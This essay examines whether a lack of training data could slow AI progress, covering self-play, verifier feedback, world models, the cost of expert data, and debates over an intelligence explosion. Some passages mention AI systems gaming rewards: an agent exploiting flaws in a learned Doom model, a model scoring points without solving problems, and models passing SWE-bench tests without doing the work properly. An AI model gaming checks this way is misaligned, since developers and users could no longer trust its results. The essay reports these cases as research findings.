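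### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by trial and error, starting from random moves and the rules.

AlphaZero's neural network estimates how promising each move is and who will probably win. Before each move in training, the program used these estimates to explore 800 possible continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network would have made alone. Training then adjusted the network's estimates to match the choices made after this search and the results of the games. The improved network guided the next search, which produced better games to learn from.

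AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It then played Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, which is at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so the results of all 44 million training games would fit in 9 megabytes. The rules of chess determine who wins any sequence of moves, so strictly speaking these results were not new information. AlphaZero had used an enormous amount of computing to find out what the rules imply.

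An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, shows how imitating people can hold a system back. DeepMind trained one network on games between human experts and another of the same design on games it played against itself. The network trained on human games was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught network beat it within a day of training.

### One bit per attempt

Language models learn mathematics and coding in a similar way. A verifier checks the model's answer against the known one or runs its program against tests. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that this training raised its R1-Zero model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without using any worked solutions in that stage.

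A verdict of pass or fail carries little information. If a model passes with probability p, the average information in the verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is highest when p is one half, where it equals 1 bit. A verdict that the developer could have predicted conveys less.

| Chance of passing | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
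| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |
| 0% | none |

Ordinary text provides much more information than pass-or-fail feedback. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a token carries about 2.8 bits that a model like Chinchilla can't predict, so 10,000 tokens carry about 28,000 bits. An attempt of the same length at a mathematical problem yields one bit at most. Many of the bits in text are useless, such as those that record an author's choice between two synonyms, but the difference helps explain why reinforcement learning takes so many attempts. It also explains why developers pretrain on human text first, since a model that fails every attempt learns nothing from the results.

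A model can, however, learn things from a verifier's verdict that it can't learn from imitation. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people would write, even if they are wrong, while a good verifier rewards only what works. Solving easier problems also helps the model solve harder ones. Suppose a proof needs ten unusual steps, and the model takes each one only 10% of the time. It would succeed about once in ten billion attempts. An easier problem that needs just two of the steps would take about a hundred attempts. If practice on such problems makes the model take each step 90% of the time, it will solve the ten-step problem in about 35% of attempts, even if no person has ever written that proof.

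Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether this happens in practice. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models many attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning. With enough attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. This suggests that the training had mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally. The study does not show what longer training on harder problems can achieve.

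Verifiers can also give more than one bit of information. A compiler reports the line where a program went wrong, and a proof checker reports which step fails. Developers can score partial progress too, although this creates more ways for a model to earn points without solving the problem.

### A proof without new measurements

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, reports that computer programs checked a formal version of the proof.

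The problem is about operators, which are rules that move the points of a space in a regular way. Rotating ordinary space, for example, leaves the axis of rotation in place. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space also maps some smaller part of that space into itself, other than the part that contains only zero. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such part into itself.

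Finding this out required no measurements, because the answer followed from axioms that mathematicians had written down long before, though nobody had managed to derive it. The proof shows that an AI system can get beyond everything in its training data, without new data from the world, when it can search widely and check the result. It does not show how much of Claude's ability came from trial and error and how much from reading human mathematics.

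### Practice inside a world model

A chess program can simulate its game perfectly, but few real tasks have an exact simulator. A system can instead learn a world model from recordings and practise inside it. The new information comes from the recordings, and practising in the model lets the system learn more from them.

Dreamer 4 learned to predict the effects of actions from 2,500 hours of Minecraft video, and it learned to play without interacting with the game. It used reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, with rewards based on events marked in the recordings. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings, and it outperformed an earlier system that had used about 100 times as much data. Obtaining diamonds takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in only 0.7% of its games.

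EfficientZero V2, from 2024, plays the real game for only about two hours. It learns a model of the game as it plays, uses it to look ahead before each move, and later revisits old experience with its improved model. On 26 Atari games, its average score was 2.43 on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. The average is high partly because it far outscored the tester in a few games. Its median was 1.29, and it did worse than the tester on 11 of the 26. The hard games include those where points are rare and a player has to explore for a long time.

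An agent that practices inside a world model also learns the model's mistakes. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned copy of the game *Doom*. The agent found movements that kept the monsters in the copy from firing. It scored 2,086 in the copy but 193 in the real game, slightly below random play. Adding randomness to the copy made it harder to exploit, and the score in the real game rose to 1,092.

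Small errors also accumulate. If each imagined step has a 1% chance of departing from what would really happen, a sequence of 100 steps stays accurate 37% of the time, and a sequence of 500 steps stays accurate less than 1% of the time. Frequent checks against reality keep the sequences short, but each check requires new data.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems will soon have little left to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. They expect future systems to learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years instead of in short conversations. Rewards would be based on the measured effects of a system's actions, so a health assistant might learn from a user's sleep and heart rate, and a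 tutor from exam results.

Silver and Sutton argue that a system that imitates people also learns the errors of their time. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton's best example of a recent system is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

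Silver left Google DeepMind in early 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company aiming to build a system that discovers knowledge through its own experience, without relying on human data. AlphaProof supports a weaker version of this idea, because it began with human proofs. Learning entirely from scratch has worked best in games, where the rules are fixed and the program can play millions of times.

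A related argument is that superintelligence needs both exploration, to find strategies that nobody has tried, and ground truth, to show which of them work. This is convincing for questions that existing data can't answer, such as the side effects of a new drug, but it doesn't apply to every ability beyond the human level. No person has read all of medicine, chemistry and engineering, so a system that combined them well could find connections that experts have missed. It could also surpass any one expert by matching the best person in each field. New data would matter most once a system had made those gains, or where existing records are wrong.

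### When the verifier makes mistakes

Even an imperfect check can make synthetic data much more useful. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which synthetic data selected by a verifier did far better than unchecked data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset. But a verifier that works well on easy problems can fail on hard ones. If it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, wrong answers will make up a larger share of what it accepts on hard problems, where fewer of the answers it checks are right.

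| Share of attempts that are right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

On problems that a model can barely solve, most of the answers this verifier accepts are wrong, and training on them would make those mistakes more common. A formal proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so mathematicians can use it even when only one attempt in a million succeeds. No comparable checker exists for legal strategies or diagnoses, and developers often have another model grade such answers. If that model gives higher grades to long, confident answers, training will produce more of them.

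*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found the same pattern in a simplified mathematical setting. Filtering a model's output helps at first because it removes noise, but over many rounds the result converges to what the verifier knows. A biased verifier leads it away from the truth. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes this as moving the collapse instead of preventing it, and gives a limit on the harm. If rewards range from 0 to C, and the verifier's judgements differ from the truth by ε nats, the long-run reward can fall short of what the verifier indicates by up to

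C × √(2ε).

A difference of 0.02 nats could therefore lower the reward by up to 20% of its maximum. Estimating ε requires a set of cases whose answers are known from another source, preferably cases chosen to fool the verifier.

Forethought is more optimistic about data above the level of human experts, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. A model could also think for a long time to produce a better answer than usual, then train on that answer so that it comes more quickly. This works if the extra thinking improves the answer. But if the model's first idea and its review rest on the same false belief, more thinking makes the error more persuasive without correcting it.

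## Whether a lack of data could hold back superintelligence

For work such as legal strategy or diagnosis, developers lack both a reliable way to check answers and records of how people do the work. A law firm's court filings, for example, leave out the arguments it dropped and the conversation that persuaded a client to settle. Some forecasters think gaps like this will delay superintelligence by years, because somebody has to fill them field by field. Others expect AI systems to become such efficient learners that filling them will take months.

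### Where the text is the work

Programming is the main exception. A program is text, and public repositories hold finished code along with tests, bug reports and earlier versions. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026), a former researcher at the institute GovAI, argues that this is one reason AI has advanced faster in coding than elsewhere. A model that predicts code well is already doing part of a programmer's job, whereas text about most other jobs only describes them or gives advice. Training on advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed's example is the card game Dominion. Players have published plenty of strategy advice, and Claude writes convincingly about the game without being very good at it.

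The contrast is too sharp in places. Contracts, audits and news reports are text too, and a code repository leaves out most of what a programmer tried before the version that worked. A lot of office work also leaves traces in email, calendars and the edit histories of shared documents, though companies keep these private and an AI developer would have to negotiate for them. There may be no record of a sales visit, or of a nurse's decision to look in on a patient a second time.

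### What expert-made data costs

AI companies pay specialists to produce some of the data they lack. *The data black hole at the center of AI* mentions advertisements for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write templates for market research, and people to turn old documents into polished Word files. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue estimates that suppliers of such data earn roughly $7 billion a year in total. He expects AI companies to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030, which would require spending to almost double every year. Companies also make data themselves, and some guesses are that this uses around 20% of their computing, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer.

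A practice environment for reinforcement learning takes more work than a single written example. According to Reed, an engineer at the company Mechanize spends a week building an environment that addresses one failure observed in a leading model. *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, by Hanania, includes a notice in which Mechanize offers engineers a base salary of $300,000 to $400,000. A week's work therefore costs about $6,000 to $8,000 in salary, excluding bonuses and computing. The whole $7 billion would buy about a million such environments a year, which would take some 20,000 engineers to build.

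Developers may run short of suitable experts before they run short of money. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that training models to resist prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) requires experts in attacking AI systems, and that the supply of these experts is limited. He warned that a company that tries to move too fast will "just produce slop". Recording experts at work would avoid much of this labour, but the recordings are probably too unstructured for current methods.

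High costs per skill need not deter developers, because every copy of a model has the skills that the model has learned. If a skill costs $10 million to teach and is used a billion times, it adds one cent to the cost of each use. As willdepue points out, the last gaps in a job can even be the most valuable to fill, since a system that does 99% of a job still needs a person beside it. Developers can therefore afford to teach models one skill at a time, but Reed and Davidson disagree about whether they will have to.

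### Why Reed expects a slow arrival

Reed grants that AI systems may soon automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly lead to a system that surpasses people in every field. He starts from the claim that people need practice to get good at most things, and that AI does too. Models have outscored law graduates on the bar exam while losing at noughts and crosses, which suggests that they get good at what they train on rather than acquiring a single general ability. GPT-6's partial success at designing proteins, which it wasn't mainly trained to do, is some evidence against this.

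Reed also argues that AI companies lack the data for their models to practise most things. He doubts, for instance, that any of them has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's army most. Better sample efficiency would not help if the relevant data does not exist, because a learner that needs a thousandth of the data still needs some. willdepue makes the same point about knowledge that exists only in people's heads. They are right that a learner needs some data, but few tasks have no related data at all. A drone designer can draw on aerodynamics, repair manuals and soldiers' accounts, and a very good learner would get more out of these sources than current models do.

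Reed thinks simulated practice fails too, because a system has to judge its own success at tasks it does not yet understand. He cites SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading. An isolated system that uses such tests to improve itself could get better at passing them while hardly improving at the work itself. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

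Reed's most original claim is that some data does not exist anywhere until someone puts a product on the market. He adapts an argument that the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek made against central planning. The number of people on a street who will pay $18 for a new noodle dish depends on what else they could eat and how the restaurant next door responds. No database contains that number, because the customers have not yet decided and the neighbour has not yet reacted. Reed compares this with the board game Twilight Imperium. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the plan is useless within minutes of other people starting to play.

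Reed concludes that the data for superintelligence in most fields will come only from using AI throughout the economy. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss two ways this could slow development. Developers have to wait for a system to fail in real conditions before it can learn from the failure, and people may not want to be its test subjects.

The point about markets is sound, but it applies to people as well. Even the best restaurateur in a city doesn't know in advance whether a dish will sell. To do better, a superintelligence would only have to make better first guesses and learn more from each week's sales. It would still need some contact with the market, but how long that takes depends on how many trials it needs, and so on its sample efficiency. Reed answers that automated researchers could not perfect a method for learning on the job without a varied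 set of real problems to test it on.

### Automating AI research

Davidson's essay for Forethought divides the future into three phases. AI systems first become as good as people at AI research, then improve rapidly in a software intelligence explosion, and finally learn the other jobs in the economy. Davidson thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the first phase. Code is abundant, but there are few records of good research judgement, such as knowing which experiment is worth running. If reinforcement learning keeps generalizing poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of their work.

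The amount of text is a smaller problem. At 20 tokens per parameter, the training run of C = 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI projects for 2030 would use

D = √(C/0.3) ≈ 820 trillion tokens,

far more than the 300 trillion or so that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for public text. But a developer with only 300 trillion tokens could spend the same computation on a model with 110 trillion parameters instead of 41 trillion. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the loss would be less than 0.001 nats higher. The formula is unreliable for models this large relative to their data, so the true cost is probably higher. Still, a shortage of ordinary text looks more like a nuisance than a wall.

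The latest results show no sign of a slowdown either. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss on a fixed sample of text fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. But the sample comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so the result is only weak evidence about fields where data is scarce.

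These gains have changed some minds. Earlier in 2026 Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, and in June he stressed how much expert data each new skill required. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He cites the evaluation organization METR, which found that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because it used AI in its research. He also compares AI research with mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems but cannot ask profound new questions. That weakness matters in mathematics because mathematicians want understanding, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change improves its models, which it can measure.

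Others doubt that AI research is so easy to measure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to surpass people within a few years at engineering large computing clusters. This would make experiments much easier to run, but Lambert doubts that it would make the models dramatically different. Both views are compatible with METR's finding, which concerns well-scoped tasks, but they differ from Patel's view on how much of AI research consists of such tasks.

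### Two slowdowns in an explosion

Davidson defines the second phase as beginning when a company would make about as much progress with only AI researchers as with only human ones. In an essay for Forethought, he does not expect the quantity of data to run short in this phase. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate improvements that get the same ability from less computing and data, and researchers can reuse the same dataset in many experiments. But Davidson expects two other shortages to slow the explosion.

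One concern is data quality. Developers have so far improved their data mainly by drawing on skill that people already had. They filter out poor writing, pay experts for demonstrations, and turn existing software into exercises. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once AI systems are better than the best people, nobody can give them better demonstrations. The systems would have to build better data from scratch, for example by setting exercises harder than any existing software. Davidson expects this to work but to take scarce computing power.

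AI systems may also lack data about new ideas. By the time they match human researchers, they will have been trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about existing methods, such as the Transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. If they invent a successor, no such literature will exist. A single paper on the new method would not help much, because models learn a concept by seeing it used in many contexts. AI systems could therefore fall behind people in using methods the systems had invented, even while matching them on older ones. Davidson calls the extra effort needed to learn a new method a "paradigm tax". AI systems can make that effort by writing the missing literature, or avoid it by improving their learning until a few examples are enough.

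Davidson argues that neither shortage would prevent acceleration, because each makes every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose the first step of an explosion takes 12 months and each later step takes half as long as the one before. If missing data makes every step take 1.5 times as long, the steps still halve. If the factor grows from one step to the next, the result can be very different:

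| Step | No missing data (months) | Factor always 1.5 | Factor starts at 1.5 and grows by half each step | Factor starts at 1.5 and doubles each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 18 |
| Total | 22.5 | 33.8 | 49.2 | 72 |

The factor could grow if each generation of systems evaluated the next one's training data and passed on its own mistakes. It could also shrink as learning became more efficient, as Davidson expects. He would be surprised if the two slowdowns together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

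That guess roughly agrees with an experiment. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and the student Jerry Han trained small models on different combinations of open datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by 3.7. Using both improved efficiency 1.57 times a year, while newer recipes alone improved it 1.24 times. If the gains from data stopped completely and the gains from recipes continued, the same improvement would take

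ln 1.57 / ln 1.24 ≈ 2.1

times as long. The agreement is partly luck. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 50 million times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and careful selection of data may matter less for large models. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, however, likewise concludes that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress.

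The gains from data may not stop when AI surpasses human experts. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) points out that these gains came mainly from better filtering and better synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers did this work without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers could presumably continue it. But most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get.

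Davidson thinks computing power is a more likely obstacle than data, because some improvements to algorithms help only in larger training runs, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would not have many more chips for such runs. He had not changed his mind about data by November, according to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

### How far learning methods transfer

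Davidson's third phase begins with systems that are superb at AI research but have never done most other jobs. They would have to learn those jobs quickly from little data, using methods that AI researchers had developed inside a data centre. Critics object that AI systems generalize poorly, but Davidson replies in an essay for Forethought that this is true of a trained network and not of the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, yet AlphaZero's training method worked for both. Human learning evolved among hunters but also works for string theory. Patel adds that researchers invented the Transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and that both proved useful far more widely.

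These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but Davidson's argument also requires the ability to learn from little data to transfer. AlphaZero had to play millions of new games to learn Go. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied Transformers to pictures in 2020, the models did worse than older designs after training on about a million images and pulled ahead only with far larger datasets. The human brain remains the only good evidence that the ability to learn from little data transfers.

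Davidson proposes developing such a method on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones, and repeating until it transfers well. The tests might include an unfamiliar online game, specialized accounting software and a badly designed government computer system. This answers much of Reed's complaint that an isolated data centre has no varied problems to learn from. But a method that passes these tests might still fail at physical work or with people who change their behaviour in response. Transformer mentions self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop partly because safety concerns limit how fast developers can try things on real roads.

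### A thousand people with cameras

Forethought also offers an estimate of how long it would take to collect the data. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 years

of working experience, which Davidson rounds to 300. That is several times what anyone acquires in a career, so it should be plenty for a system that learns as efficiently as a person.

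American statistics list a little over 800 occupations. Covering a thousand would take a million people, each recording about 600 hours, or a third of a working year of 1,800 hours. The total of about 600 million hours is 600 times the largest collection of tracked human motion so far. Paying each person an extra $20 an hour would cost $12 billion, well within willdepue's forecast for 2030. At one frame a second and 70 tokens a frame, the recordings would come to about 150 trillion tokens, less than five times DeepSeek's training set. Developers could afford to collect these recordings and train on them.

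The recordings would miss some rare events. If events strike workers independently, the 333 years of recordings for one job would contain:

| How often one worker meets the event | Expected number in the recordings | Chance that it does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 333 | practically zero |
| Once in 10 years | 33 | practically zero |
| Once in 100 years | 3.3 | 4% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.33 | 72% |

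In a profession with a million members, something that happens once in a thousand years of work happens about a thousand times a year. Most human experts have no first-hand experience of it, so they prepare with accident reports, simulators and colleagues' stories. An AI system could use the same sources.

Events that affect everyone at once are a worse problem, because adding people does not help. Recordings made during four months of economic calm would not show a recession, even if a million people made them. Recordings made between May and August would also miss American tax accountants' busiest months.

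The recordings would show few long projects from start to finish. If people work on projects of L months one after another, each four-month recording contains (4 − L)/L complete projects on average. A thousand recordings would therefore contain 3,000 complete one-month projects, about 333 complete three-month projects, and none longer than four months. A system could watch the start of one hospital's construction and the end of another's, but not how a decision in the first month caused trouble in the eighteenth. Old emails and meeting notes could link some of these stages, but otherwise someone would have to keep recording until the project ended.

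A recording also shows only what the expert chose to do, not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Apprentices learn some of this by trying things and making mistakes. For roles that only one person fills, Davidson expects AI systems would have to shadow that person, which takes longer than pooling a thousand recordings.

Reed outlined to Transformer a scenario in which every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, described their work aloud and answered an AI system's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings just to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that working out how to use the new kind of data would take longer still. He thinks such delays could add several years. His account fits current learning methods better than the ones Davidson expects by then, which would cope with messy recordings as people cope with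 messy experience.

### Employers who refuse

Davidson is more worried that companies will refuse to share what they know than about the time it would take to record it. Private knowledge often keeps a company ahead of its competitors, and AI suppliers commonly promise business customers never to train on their data. A commenter on willdepue's essay expects most large companies to insist that suppliers keep none of their data, and says that many publishers who sold text to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it.

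In an essay for Forethought, Davidson suggests two kinds of deal an AI company could offer a firm for its data. It could pay more than the data is worth to the firm, perhaps in shares, because the data could create value across the economy. Or it could train a version of its system that works only for that firm, an option Davidson finds more convincing. He admits that managers might still hold out, that employees might resist training their replacements, and that the law might delay some uses of customer data. But once one firm in a competitive industry has automated its work, its rivals will find it hard not to follow. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in such industries within a year of the explosion.

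Hospitals, courts and schools face much less competition, and they hold data that a very general system would need. Exclusive deals would also make it harder to build a single system that surpasses people at everything, because a thousand firms could each have an AI system that had learned the firm's own work without any one system having learned from all of them. Reed thinks owners of data have far more bargaining power than they realize, and urges them to use it. He also thinks AI companies may enter industries themselves, one at a time, and in a footnote to his essay he imagines Anthropic building factories whose workers wear cameras and motion sensors. That would get around refusals, but only as fast as a company can build factories and hire people.

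Kapoor and colleagues would expect delays even with full access to data, because they think organizations change more slowly than AI does. Narayanan predicts that people will hand over to AI any task they understand well enough to specify, and keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. New employees learn much of that work without anyone specifying it, so his prediction also depends on whether AI systems can do the same.

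### What each side should see by 2028

Some forecasts will soon be easy to check. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) reports that members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect an AI system that can take over AI research in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of that group gives an over 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

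More record results in mathematics and coding would do little to settle the dispute over data, since Reed and Davidson both expect them. If Reed is right, the leading models of 2028 will still be much weaker in fields where they have had no chance to practise, and they will improve in a new field mainly after companies in that field start using them. In that case, developers will also keep increasing their spending on expert data, which would reach about $26 billion in 2028 on willdepue's path, and they will compete for exclusive data or buy companies to get it.

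If Davidson is right, and if AI systems have automated AI research by 2028, the amount of data needed to teach a model each new skill should be falling steeply. Developers might still spend more on experts for a while as they hurried to cover more jobs. If AI research has not been automated by 2028, most of Davidson's argument will remain untested, because it concerns what happens after that automation. He already accepts that a lack of data might delay it.

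Employment will be harder to interpret. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. But cheaper software can increase demand for engineers even while AI does more of their work, so higher demand would not show that a lack of data was holding AI back.

Researchers could test this directly by giving a model and a newly hired person the same unfamiliar job, in a field for which the developer had bought no data, and comparing how much practice each needed to become competent. The job should last several months and involve customers who react to what the model or person does. If the model needed no more practice than the person, Reed's main argument would be seriously weakened. If it needed a thousand times as much, developers would still have to collect data for each job.
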